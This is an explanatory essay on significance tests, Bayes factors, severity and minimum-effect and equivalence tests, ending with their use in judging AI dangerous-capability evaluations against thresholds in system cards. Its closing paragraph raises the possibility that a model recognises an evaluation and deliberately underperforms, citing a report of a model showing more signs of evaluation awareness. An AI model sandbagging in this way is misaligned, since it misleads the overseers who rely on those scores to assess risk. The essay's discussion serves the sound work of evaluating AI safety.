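Mayo also objects that a point mass can make a researcher very likely to miss a real discrepancy. If the true mean is 0.02, about 85 per cent of studies with 10,000 people will give a Bayes factor in favour of zero. But if the true mean is zero, only about 0.2 per cent will give one against it. The Bayes factor behaves here like a significance test with a cut-off of about 3 standard errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how important it is to detect an effect of 0.02.

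### Comparing two values

Some statisticians and philosophers want to avoid priors, so they use the law of likelihood instead. Under this law, data favour one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Critics of significance tests have used the law to argue that these tests can reject a hypothesis that the data support.

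Suppose 400 people improve by 0.1 points on average, which is just significant with the researcher's usual cut-off of 2 standard errors. Now compare a true mean of 0 with a true mean of 0.24. The average is 2 standard errors above 0 and 2.8 below 0.24, so the likelihood ratio in favour of 0 is

$$\frac{e^{-2^2/2}}{e^{-2.8^2/2}} = e^{1.92} \approx 6.8$$

The test rejects a mean of 0 in favour of a positive mean, but the data favour 0 over this particular positive mean. The philosopher Elliott Sober presents this as an odd feature of significance tests.

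Mayo replies that the test never supported a mean of 0.24. The test's alternative hypothesis is that the mean is above zero. The claim that the mean is at least 0.24 has a severity of 0.003, because a course that added 0.24 points would nearly always produce an average above 0.1. In this example, 0.24 is a bad inference under both methods, and the oddity comes from treating a rejection of zero as support for every positive value.

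They part company when the sample is smaller. The next table compares 0.24 with 0 after three just-significant results.

| n | Observed average | Likelihood ratio | Severity of "mean > 0.24" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4 | 5.4 to 1 for 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 6.8 to 1 for 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 6.8 to 1 for 0 | 0.003 |

With 100 people, the data favour 0.24 over 0 by nearly 7 to 1, but the severity of "mean > 0.24" is only 0.34. The likelihood ratio compares only how well those two values fit the data, and leaves out values such as 0.15, which fit almost as well as 0.24. It therefore doesn't show whether the mean is at least 0.24.

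### Exact p-values and bare reports

Statisticians have disagreed about whether a given significance level is stronger evidence in a large study or a small one. Richard Royall, a leading advocate of likelihood methods, explained in 1986 that the answer depends on whether the reader knows the exact p-value, say 0.05, or only that it was below 0.05.

The likelihood ratios in the last table apply to a reader who knows the exact result. For a reader who knows only that the test rejected the null hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is the power against 0.24 divided by the significance level. With 100 people these are 0.66 and 0.023, which give a ratio of 29 to 1 in favour of 0.24 over 0. With 400 people the power is 0.997 and the ratio is 44 to 1, but if the reader also learns that the result was only just significant, the ratio becomes 6.8 to 1 in favour of 0.

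The two readings are consistent. If the course added 0.24 points, a study of 400 people would almost certainly reject the null hypothesis, and usually by a wide margin. A reader told only that the null was rejected has to average over all possible rejections, so she has good reason to change her mind if she learns that this one was barely significant.

A bare report of rejection is better evidence of some effect when it comes from a larger study, but it is weaker evidence about the effect's size. With 100 people, a rejection is about 10 times as probable if the mean is 0.24 as it is if the mean is 0.05. With 10,000 people, either mean would almost always lead to rejection, so the report doesn't help the reader choose between them.

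### The share of rejections that are true

Methodologists often treat significance testing as a way of screening many hypotheses, much as doctors screen patients for a disease. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypothetical effects, of which 10 per cent are real, with a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. Of the 900 effects that don't exist, 45 will reach significance. If the power is 0.2, so will 20 of the 100 real ones, and 20 of the 65 rejections, or 31 per cent, will be correct. If the power is 0.8, 80 of 125 will be correct, or 64 per cent. In general, with a share $\pi$ of real effects and a significance level $\alpha$,

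$$\text{share of rejections that are true} = \frac{\pi \times \text{power}}{\pi \times \text{power} + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}$$

This is a strong argument against running small studies, but, like a bare report of significance, it covers all rejections, including those far beyond the cut-off. The next table adds the share of real effects among results with a p-value almost exactly 0.05, assuming that every real effect has the size used to calculate the power.

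| Power | Real effects among all rejections | Real effects among results with p ≈ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 69% | 2% |

When a test has a power of 0.99 to detect an effect of a given size, a real effect of that size would rarely produce a p-value as high as 0.05. A scientist who gave the effect a 10 per cent probability before the test should therefore give it a lower probability after getting such a p-value.

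The philosopher Colin Howson considered a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is wrong 5 per cent of the time for both the healthy and the sick. A randomly chosen person who tests positive has only about a 2 per cent chance of being ill. Howson concluded that a theory of testing based on error rates is unsound, because it would treat the positive result as good evidence of illness. Mayo accepts such calculations when someone has drawn a case at random from a population with a known share of true cases, but she objects to applying them to a particular scientific hypothesis, which nobody drew at random from a pool. *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier, 2025) reviews her long argument about this with Howson and the philosopher Peter Achinstein.

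Dethier sides with Mayo on this charge. Fisher, Neyman and Pearson all distinguished cases with a known prior probability from cases without one, and intended significance tests for the second kind. Achinstein's version of the objection is that people want to know how probable a hypothesis is, and error rates don't measure that. Dethier answers with the example of a lottery. Someone who holds one of 10,000 tickets can be 99.99 per cent sure that it will lose, but he would be just as sure if he held the winning ticket. Many philosophers deny that he knows it will lose, because his belief doesn't depend on whether it is true, and error rates measure that kind of dependence.

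Mayo answers the disease case with the example of Isaac, a student from a town where only one student in 1,000 is ready for college. He passes a test with the same error rates as the medical one. If an admissions officer uses the town's rate as the prior probability for Isaac, she will conclude that he is almost certainly not ready, even though he passed. Mayo thinks this is plainly unfair to Isaac, because it lets facts about his neighbours outweigh a good test of his own ability.

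A Bayesian can answer that the town's rate is still relevant information, even if it shouldn't automatically become Isaac's prior probability. His result is also strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds that he is ready by 19. If he passed two more tests with independent errors, even the admissions officer who began with the town's rate would put the probability that he is ready at 0.87. Dethier concludes that neither side can settle the dispute with examples like these.

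Mayo's objection has little force when a journal editor uses the screening model, because the editor does face a pool of results and wants to know how many are false. A researcher with one result is in Isaac's position. She would have to decide which pool her hypothesis belongs to, and the share of true hypotheses in that pool is usually a guess. If half the hypotheses in the pool are true instead of 10 per cent, 80 per cent of rejections are correct with a power of 0.2 and 94 per cent with a power of 0.8.

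### A Bayesian form of severity

Many Bayesians say severity should play no part in judging a result, because once the data are in, the likelihoods contain all the evidence. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) disagree in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*. They think Bayesians should care about severe tests, but should consider severity when choosing hypotheses and designing the experiment.

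For them, a severe test compares specific hypotheses that make contrasting predictions. They measure its value by the expected absolute logarithm of the Bayes factor, which is high if the experiment will probably give strong evidence for one hypothesis or the other. They use an invented trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder as an example. The vague hypothesis is that the first treatment's success rate is below 50 per cent and the second's is above 50 per cent. The specific hypothesis is that the first rate is between 20 and 30 per cent and the second is between 70 and 80 per cent. They compare each hypothesis with a model that allows any pair of rates.

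Suppose the treatments succeed with 5 of 20 and 15 of 20 patients respectively, as both hypotheses lead us to expect. The Bayes factor is 16.5 for the specific hypothesis and 3.9 for the vague one. The vague hypothesis covers a quarter of all pairs of rates, so its Bayes factor cannot exceed 4, however many patients take part. The specific hypothesis covers 1 per cent, so its limit is 100, but it also loses support much faster if the rates fall outside its range. The expected absolute log Bayes factor is 6.32 for the specific hypothesis and 3.14 for the vague one. The difference quantifies Meehl's and Lykken's view that a theory earns more credit by predicting the size of an effect than by predicting its direction.

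Van Dongen and colleagues also want to limit the probability of misleading evidence. They consider comparing two groups of 36 people when the true difference is 0.4 standard deviations. They don't count this as a severe test, because the Bayes factor favours the hypothesis of no difference by more than 3 to 1 in 9.6 per cent of such experiments and is inconclusive in 55.1 per cent.

Van Dongen and colleagues criticise Mayo's version of severity for ignoring the normal state of affairs. In her example of a water plant, the normal temperature is 150 degrees, the emergency level is 153, and 100 measurements average 152 with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true mean is above 153 has a severity of 0.16. They point out that the severity would be the same if the normal temperature were 100 degrees, although the plant would then obviously need to act.

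Mayo replies that an average so far above the normal value would first make her suspect the thermometer. She adds that 153 degrees fits the data far better than 100 does, but so does 154, and that a better fit is no reason to infer that the water is that hot. She is right about the inference. The plant's manager might still act, because the data don't rule out 153 degrees and waiting could be disastrous, but acting would be a judgement about risk.

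Her main objection is that the Bayesian version doesn't ensure that a claim with strong evidence has passed a severe test. One reason is that the two hypotheses may leave out other possibilities. If one hypothesis is that 90 per cent of swans are white and the other is that all are black, a single white swan refutes the second but hardly tests the first, since the true figure might be 30 per cent.

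The other reason is that a Bayes factor does not depend on how the researcher searched for her result. Suppose the course does nothing, and she calculates the colleague's Bayes factor in 20 separate subgroups of 100 people. Each subgroup has about a 0.9 per cent chance of producing a Bayes factor above 3 in favour of an effect, but the chance that at least one does is 16 per cent. A Bayesian might give a low prior probability to an effect that appears in only one subgroup. Mayo replies that the search is at fault, whether or not the effect is believable.

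Van Dongen and colleagues write that there is evidence for a claim if and only if the Bayes factor is high enough and the probability of misleading evidence is low. Mayo finds this inconsistent with their statement that the severity of the test doesn't change the evaluation after the experiment. She is right about that sentence, but their wider position is consistent if they mean severity as a standard for planning experiments. In that case, their position gives readers no way to decide whether to discount a particular Bayes factor that came from a search.

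Mayo goes too far in saying that a researcher who may stop whenever she likes can always find strong Bayes factor evidence against a true null hypothesis. This is true if the alternative is whatever average the researcher has observed, but not if it is a prior fixed in advance, as the colleague's was. If the mean is zero, his Bayes factor against the null hypothesis has an expected value of 1 at every sample size, and the probability that it ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten, however long he collects data.

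Mayo recommends that Bayesians report a severity assessment next to the Bayes factor. For the average of 0.0196 from 10,000 people, the colleague would report a Bayes factor of 14.7 in favour of a mean of exactly zero, a severity of 0.975 for "mean > 0" and a severity of 0.999 for "mean ≤ 0.05". A reader who cares only about effects larger than 0.05 could then ignore the dispute about zero.

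## Tests built around the smallest effect that matters

A researcher can decide on the smallest effect that would matter for her purposes, called the smallest effect of interest, and use that value in the null hypothesis instead of zero.

*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, traces the idea behind these tests to Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, who suggested in 1954 that researchers test whether two means differ by more than "the smallest difference of practical interest". Psychologists took up the idea later. Ronald Serlin and Daniel Lapsley proposed a "good-enough principle" in 1985, and Kevin Murphy and Brett Myors introduced the term "minimum-effect test" in *Testing the hypothesis that treatments have negligible effects* (1999), which supplied tables for running such tests alongside the usual ones.

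### The minimum-effect test

Suppose the training course is worth running only if it adds more than 0.1 points. The researcher's null hypothesis is now that $\mu$ is at most 0.1, and she rejects it if the sample average is more than 2 standard errors above 0.1. Her cut-off is

$$0.1 + \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The cut-off for this test is 0.2 with 400 people and 0.12 with 10,000. As the sample grows, it approaches 0.1, whereas the cut-off for the original test approaches 0.

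| n | Cut-off | Rejects if μ = 0.02 | if μ = 0.1 | if μ = 0.15 | if μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | <0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.2 | <0.01 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | <0.01 | 0.02 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.102 | <0.01 | 0.02 | >0.99 | >0.99 |

With a million people, a course that adds 0.02 points was almost certain to produce a significant result. It now has practically no chance of doing so, and that chance falls as the sample grows. A rejection is also evidence about the size of the effect, because it gives the claim "mean > 0.1" a severity of at least 0.977.

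The test is still highly sensitive to discrepancies from 0.1. With a million people, it will reject 84 per cent of the time if the true mean is 0.103, which is only 0.003 higher. This is harmless if 0.1 really is the smallest effect of interest, because a course that adds 0.103 points has an effect large enough to matter.

The price is a larger sample. With a cut-off of 1.96 standard errors, a test has 80 per cent power when the true mean lies 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard errors above the null value. The number of people needed is therefore

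$$n = \left(\frac{2.8}{\mu - \mu_0}\right)^2$$

where $\mu_0$ is the null value. If the true mean is 0.15, the researcher needs about 350 people when the null value is 0 and about 3,140 when it is 0.1. The distance to the null value is a third as large, so the sample has to be nine times as large. If she plans for 350 people and then runs the minimum-effect test anyway, her power is only about 15 per cent.

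Many researchers seem to make this mistake. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, reviewed 42 psychology articles that used some kind of minimum-effect test. They counted 60 choices of a smallest effect of interest. The reviewed studies included a power analysis for 30 of these, but only seven of those analyses were for a minimum-effect test.

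A minimum-effect test also helps screen out background correlations like those Meehl found among Minnesota students. Some psychologists suggest testing whether a correlation exceeds 0.1, because theoretically irrelevant correlations are often smaller than that. In a sample of 55,000, an observed correlation of about 0.009 is enough to reject the hypothesis that the true correlation is zero, but rejecting the hypothesis that it is at most 0.1 requires an observed correlation of about 0.108.

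According to the textbook chapter, when a minimum-effect test rejects, the effect is both statistically and practically significant. This holds only if the data are unbiased. If familiarity with the exam format adds 0.02 points to people's scores, the minimum-effect test still won't reject for a useless course. But a course that adds 0.09 points will produce an average change of 0.11, and with a million people the test will always reject. So the researcher still needs a control group if the course's true effect might be close to her boundary.

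### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

If a minimum-effect test doesn't reject its null hypothesis, the effect may be small or the sample may be too small to tell. To show that the effect is small, the researcher has to reverse the hypotheses. Her null hypothesis becomes that the effect is large enough to matter, and if she rejects it, she may conclude that the effect is too small to matter. This is an equivalence test, a method that pharmaceutical researchers developed in the 1970s and 1980s.

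When effects in either direction could matter, the usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests. In the textbook chapter's example, experimenters tire some participants by having them carry heavy boxes, and want to show that this doesn't also change their mood. They regard a difference of less than half a point on their mood scale as too small to matter, so they test whether the true difference is above −0.5 and whether it is below 0.5, each at the 0.05 level. They can claim equivalence only if both tests are significant. They don't need to correct for running two tests, because the true difference can't be beyond both boundaries at once.

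The tired group averages 4.55 and the control group 4.87, a difference of −0.32. With 15 people in each group, the standard error is 0.39. The ordinary test doesn't reject a difference of zero (p = 0.42), and the equivalence test doesn't reject a difference of −0.5 (p = 0.33). The experiment therefore doesn't show whether mood changed by an amount that matters, although many researchers would report the first result as "no difference in mood".

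With 200 people in each group and the same averages, the standard error is 0.108. The difference is now 2.96 standard errors from zero (p = 0.003) and 1.67 standard errors from −0.5 (p = 0.048). Both tests reject their null hypotheses, so the experimenters can say that carrying boxes lowers people's mood and that it lowers it by less than half a point. The second conclusion only just holds, since the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.498 to −0.142.

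The training study needs only one upper boundary. The next table applies three tests, each with a cut-off of 2 standard errors, to some possible results.

| n | Observed average | Above 0? | Above 0.1? | Below 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| 100 | 0.25 | yes | not shown | not shown |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | yes | not shown | yes |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | yes | not shown | not shown |
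| 10,000 | 0.15 | yes | yes | not shown |

An average of 0.25 from 100 people differs significantly from zero, and the equivalence test fails to show that the effect is negligible. Even together, these results don't show that the effect is large enough to matter. Only the minimum-effect test can show that, and its result is not significant.

Large samples help here because with a result such as the average of 0.05 from 10,000 people, the researcher can both reject zero and rule out an effect that matters. Equivalence tests need large samples for the same reason that minimum-effect tests do. If the course really adds 0.05 points, the researcher again needs about 3,140 people for 80 per cent power to show that it adds less than 0.1.

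### Significance levels that fall as the sample grows

Other statisticians keep the null hypothesis at zero and demand a smaller p-value from a larger sample. In 1982 the Bayesian statistician I. J. Good suggested converting every p-value to the one that he thought would be comparable in a sample of 100:

$$p_{100} = \min\left(0.5,\ p\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{10}\right)$$

A just-significant result in the training study has a p-value of 0.023. With 10,000 people, the standardised p-value would be 0.23, which is well above the usual thresholds for significance.

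Good (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, explains that for a given p-value, the Bayes factor against a point null hypothesis usually shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size. This is the source of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. He wanted to correct p-values for sample size partly to stop researchers from cheating by adding data until the p-value was small. He didn't think the correction made much difference in ordinary work, because most of the samples he had seen contained between 20 and 500 observations, and for those the square root would change the p-value by a factor of at most about 2.2.

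Samples in finance are often much larger. Kim and Ji (2015) surveyed recent articles in four leading finance journals and found that researchers used only the conventional significance levels, with little regard for sample size or power. Michaelides (2020), in *Large sample size bias in empirical finance*, offers a rule of thumb for setting the significance threshold based on sample size, and argues that finance would have far fewer significant findings if researchers accounted for sample size.

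María Eglée Pérez and Luis Pericchi set their "adaptive" significance level at each sample size so that the test and a Bayes factor lead to the same decision. The level therefore falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the sample size. *From p-Values to Posterior Probabilities of Null Hypotheses* (Vélez Ramos, Pericchi Guerra and Pérez Hernández, 2023) gives a version for comparing two proportions. A nominal level of 0.05 becomes 0.0068 with ten people in each group and 0.0018 with 100 in each.

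For the training study, these rules give approximately the following cut-offs for the observed average. Here, Good's rule starts from the usual cut-off at a sample of 100.

| n | Fixed level | Good's rule | Adaptive level | Minimum-effect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.0035 | 0.0043 | 0.102 |

Under Good's rule and the adaptive level, the smallest effect that counts as significant still shrinks as the sample grows, though more slowly. With a million people, an average improvement of 0.005 points would be significant under both.

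Error statisticians such as Mayo and Spanos, who judge a method by how often it would lead to error, object that such rules move the cut-off without stating the size of any effect. Spanos accepts that the rules can reduce the large-sample problem, but calls them ad hoc and notes that the thresholds fall to nearly zero in very large samples.

*How the Post-Data Severity Converts Testing Results into Evidence* illustrates the objection with the 9,869 babies born in Cyprus in 1995, of whom 5,152, or 52.2 per cent, were boys. The p-value for "at most half are boys" is 0.000006, and Good's standardisation raises it to 0.00006. Neither number shows how far above a half the true share is, but the severity calculation does, because it gives the claim that the share is above 51.56 per cent a severity of 0.9. If the null value is instead 18/35, or 51.43 per cent, a figure associated with Nicolas Bernoulli,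 the p-value is 0.062 and the test no longer rejects at the 0.05 level.

The objection is right about rules that depend only on the sample size. But a researcher can also lower the significance level with a particular effect size in mind. This is closer to the reasoning of Lehmann, who thought the choice of level should take account of the test's power against the alternatives of interest. Suppose the researcher wants to distinguish a mean of 0 from a mean of 0.1 and considers the two possible errors equally bad. She should then put the cut-off for the sample mean halfway between them, at 0.05, whatever the sample size, because the cut-off depends on the smallest effect of interest. Each error has a probability of 0.16 with 400 people and less than one in three million with 10,000, so the significance level falls steeply as the sample grows.

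### Senn's warning

Critics of clinical trials often say that a result should be clinically relevant as well as statistically significant. Senn, in *Relevant significance?*, a 2025 guest post on Mayo's blog, warned that this demand can ruin a trial if people don't say which difference they mean. The sample size should be planned around the difference that researchers would not like to miss. This is larger than the difference they would be happy to find, and many commentators confuse the two.

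In his example, the researchers do not want to miss a true difference of 1, so they plan for 80 per cent power against it with a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. The standard error must therefore be 1/2.8, or 0.357, and any estimate above 0.7 is significant. If the estimate must also be at least 1, and the true difference is exactly 1, the estimate will fall short half the time, so the trial's chance of success drops from 80 to 50 per cent. The chance is lower still if the researchers have to prove that the difference is relevant, which requires a confidence interval that excludes any difference below 1.

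| Requirement | Estimate needed | Chance of success if the true difference is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly above 0 | 0.7 | 80% |
| Significant, and estimate at least 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 95% interval entirely above 0.7 | 1.4 | 13% |
| 95% interval entirely above 1 | 1.7 | 2.5% |

Senn's solution is to judge the result by a more modest standard than the one used to plan the trial. If the researchers would be happy to find a difference of 0.7 and the standard error is as planned, every significant result meets that standard. The trial also keeps its 80 per cent power.

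Mayo worried that readers would take this to mean that a significant result is evidence of a clinically relevant difference. But when the estimate is 0.7, the claim that the difference exceeds 0.7 has a severity of only 0.5. Senn doesn't disagree with her about the inference; he was describing what researchers could reasonably require of a trial designed in the ordinary way. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the difference exceeds 0.7 when it is really 1, they would need about 11 times as many patients.

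He defends the usual design as a way of screening drugs. A company that drops a drug after a trial will never study it again, but a company that continues will collect more information and can change its mind. At this stage, the company therefore has more reason to worry about missing a good drug than about proving exactly how good it is. This defence is weaker for a final trial, because there may be no further data, and a minimum-effect test may then be worth its cost.

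Senn also rejects planning a trial around the difference researchers believe exists. They would then need the most patients for the drugs they expect to work least well, when they could spend the money on other drugs. In his view, the planned difference should depend on the disease, not the drug.

### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

All of these tests depend on a smallest effect that matters, which researchers can't get from the data alone. Riesthuis and Cribbie describe three ways to justify it. Researchers can compare the costs and benefits of acting on an effect of a given size, ask experts to agree on a figure, or use an anchor, such as how much scores change among people who say they feel slightly better. If the training course costs 200 dollars a person and the employer values each point on the scale at 2,000 dollars, the course has to add more than 0.1 points to be worth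 the money. An employer with a cheaper course would choose a lower figure.

It helps to state the smallest effect that matters in natural units. In Riesthuis and Cribbie's example, research on whether alcohol impairs eyewitness memory, the boundary might be one correctly remembered detail of a crime. A lawyer can more easily judge whether one detail matters than whether 0.2 standard deviations does.

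In the studies covered by one review of minimum-effect tests, researchers gave no reason for 29 per cent of the boundaries. They based another 25 per cent on effect sizes from earlier studies, and 10 per cent on general benchmarks such as Cohen's labels for small and large effects. These are poor justifications because an effect can be typical of a field without being large enough to matter. The winner's curse may also have inflated the earlier estimates. Justifications are even rarer for equivalence tests. Riesthuis and Cribbie cite a 2024 review in which researchers justified their boundaries in only 23 of 122 studies.

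Researchers set 10 per cent of the boundaries after the study, and for another 17 per cent the articles didn't make the timing clear. Someone who has seen the data can pick a boundary that gives the answer she wants. Suppose 10,000 people improve by 0.09 points on average, with a standard error of 0.01. If she sets the smallest effect of interest at 0.05, the average is 4 standard errors above it, and she can use the minimum-effect test to announce an effect that matters. If she sets it at 0.15, the average is 6 standard errors below it, and she can use the equivalence test to announce that the effect is negligible.

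Both statistical claims in this example are sound. The course very probably adds more than 0.05 points and less than 0.15. But she can't defend the claim that the improvement matters, or that it doesn't, because she chose the boundary to fit the result. A dated record of the boundary would be good evidence that she hadn't fitted it to the result, but it wouldn't show that the boundary was sensible. She could have picked 0.05 in advance because she expected the course to pass.

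Readers can judge whether the effect is large enough for their purposes if the researcher also reports confidence limits, which here run from 0.07 to 0.11 points. An employer who needs an improvement of 0.05 points can see that the course is good enough, and one who needs 0.15 can see that it isn't. An employer who needs 0.1 can't tell, even with a sample of 10,000 people, because 0.1 lies between the limits.

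## Crossing a threshold in dangerous-capability evaluations

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test whether a new model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a corporate network. These dangerous-capability evaluations usually produce scores, which the company publishes in a system card, a report released with the model. If the scores are high enough, the company may announce that the model has crossed a threshold. This announcement has much the same limitation as the bare statement that the training course had a significant effect. It doesn't show how far past the threshold the model is, or whether anything dangerous begins there.

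The companies set the thresholds in safety policies they write themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of these policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They think each policy should require that if a measurable indicator of risk reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching level. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and the policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them.

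### How a score becomes a classification

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a High and a Critical level for each kind of risk it covers. In October 2026 the company released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that only approved organisations can use. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) include laboratory protocols, virology troubleshooting and knowledge of biological risks. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model answered 78.3 per cent of the questions in the knowledge test correctly, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80 per cent for High.

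The model had also refused 9.4 per cent of the questions. Safety training can make a model refuse questions it could answer correctly, so OpenAI calculated a second score that counted every refusal as correct. That score was 85.0 per cent, which made the result positive. With this adjustment, the model passed the thresholds on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept it at High for biological and chemical risks.

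Anthropic relies more on overall judgement. Its policy sets two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It explains that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1 from CB-2. *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of an earlier Anthropic card, notes that the company's policy has put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds since February 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Anthropic's later decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but wants the company to explain what higher number would have changed its mind.

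Google DeepMind published a 217-page safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes that, according to the summary of the safety assessment, Google cannot rule out that the model has crossed various thresholds. Thezvi adds that the report often gives scores without enough context to interpret them.

### Three cut-offs

A report that a model has crossed a threshold can involve three cut-offs, which are easy to confuse:

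- The significance level is a probability, often 0.05, that limits how often a test rejects a true null hypothesis.
- The score threshold is a mark on one test, such as OpenAI's 80 per cent.
- The capability threshold is a level of ability in the real world. For example, MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5.1, describes CB-2 as the risk that a model lets a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed for a novel weapon.

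A company can compare a score with a threshold without running a significance test. Suppose a test has 48 questions and a threshold of 60 per cent, so a model needs at least 29 correct answers to reach it. A model that would get 55 per cent of such questions right in the long run reaches the threshold about 27 per cent of the time, and one that would get 65 per cent right falls short about 21 per cent of the time.

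Readers can work this out from the number of questions and the number of correct answers, but companies often leave these out. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) searched nine public documents about leading models for rates of harmful output and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outputs and an exact number of trials.

### Three scores above 60 per cent

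Suppose three models take tests of different lengths, each with a score threshold of 60 per cent. The null hypothesis is that the model would get at most 60 per cent of such questions right in the long run, which makes this a minimum-effect test of the score. If the questions are independent, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 0.6}{\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed score and $n$ is the number of questions.

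| Correct answers | Score | $z$ | 95% lower limit | 95% upper limit | Severity of "true score > 65%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 of 48 | 75% | 2.1 | 64% | 84% | 0.93 |
| 630 of 1,000 | 63% | 1.9 | 60.5% | 65.5% | 0.09 |
| 6,100 of 10,000 | 61% | 2.0 | 60.2% | 61.8% | practically 0 |

Each result is only just significant, with a p-value of about 0.02, so a company could truthfully describe each model as significantly above the threshold. But none of the results is good evidence that the true score is far above 60 per cent. The model that took the short test may well be far above it, but its limits are 64 and 84 per cent, so it may also be only a little above. The 10,000-question result practically rules out a true score above 62 per cent. The 60 per cent threshold is also not necessarily a smallest effect of interest, because nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous between 59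 and 61 per cent on a test like this.

The assumption that the questions are independent is also generous. The 48-question test comes from an example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. Each question has about six laboratory steps to check, or 288 in total. The steps of one protocol are probably correlated, like the scores of trainees in the same class, so the test probably doesn't have 288 independent items.

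### Running the same questions again

Evaluators can also make a score look very precise by running the same questions many times. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, gave an unreleased OpenAI model a 322-question test of practical virology. The model scored 52.0 per cent, plus or minus 0.3, and outscored every human expert who had taken it.

If the 322 questions are a sample from all the questions a virologist might ask, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.52 \times 0.48/322}$, or 2.8 points. The reported 0.3 is far too small to include this sampling error, so it presumably reflects only how much the score varied between runs. More runs would give a more precise score on these 322 questions, but they wouldn't show how the model would do on another 322. An evaluator who used 0.3 as the standard error would call the model significantly above a threshold of 51 per cent, although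 it could easily have scored below that on a different set of questions.

Kaur found that Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model, mixed the two kinds of count, prompts and responses. The company tried 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each, 1,640 in all. Four prompts produced at least one response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. This gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the share of prompts that can draw out such a response. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

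### From a score to an ability

Even a score measured without error would not establish what the model can do outside the test. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that people who treat a score as evidence of capability rely on a theory of what it means to be capable, usually without stating it. One way to make that theory explicit is to apply the second condition for a severe test by asking whether a model that lacked the capability of concern would probably have scored lower.

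A company that fully follows McCaslin and colleagues' standard publishes which scores, if any, would "rule in" a capability, meaning they would give high confidence that the model has it, and which would "rule out" the capability. It also says whether it chose these scores before running the test.

In their sample text, an imaginary company tests a model with multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting. Science undergraduates score 60 per cent on it. The company announces in advance that a score below 60 per cent would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A score of 60 per cent or more would be only minor evidence that the model has this ability, and would require further tests.

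A fail is stronger evidence than a pass because answering the questions is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A model that could help in a laboratory would almost certainly pass, so a fail is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. But many models that couldn't help would also pass. Suppose that 95 per cent of models with the capability pass, as do half of those without it. The claim that a model lacks the capability then has a severity of 0.95 after a fail, while the claim that it has the capability has a severity of only 0.5 after a pass, however many questions the test contains.

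A test being too easy is a different problem from its being large. Suppose a test has 10,000 easy questions and a model gets 90 per cent right. Its true score is very close to 90 per cent, but this is little evidence of a dangerous capability if models without the capability also get 90 per cent. Suppose another test has 48 hard questions, and models without the capability get 20 per cent right. A model that answers 30 correctly scores 62.5 per cent, which is not significantly above a threshold of 60 per cent (p = 0.36). Yet a model whose true score was 20 per cent would do this well less than once in a billion tests. The short test gives far better evidence of the capability, although it measures the score much less precisely.

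How hard a test needs to be also depends on the capability threshold, since a test can be hard enough to check for High but too easy to check for Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses separate sets of biological tests for the two levels.

Ruling out a capability assumes that the model does as well on the test as it can. That assumption may be false if the model refuses questions, or if it recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had, and that its scores on the biological tests for High fell slightly. The newer model might know a little less biology, or the tests might have become worse at showing what it knows, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

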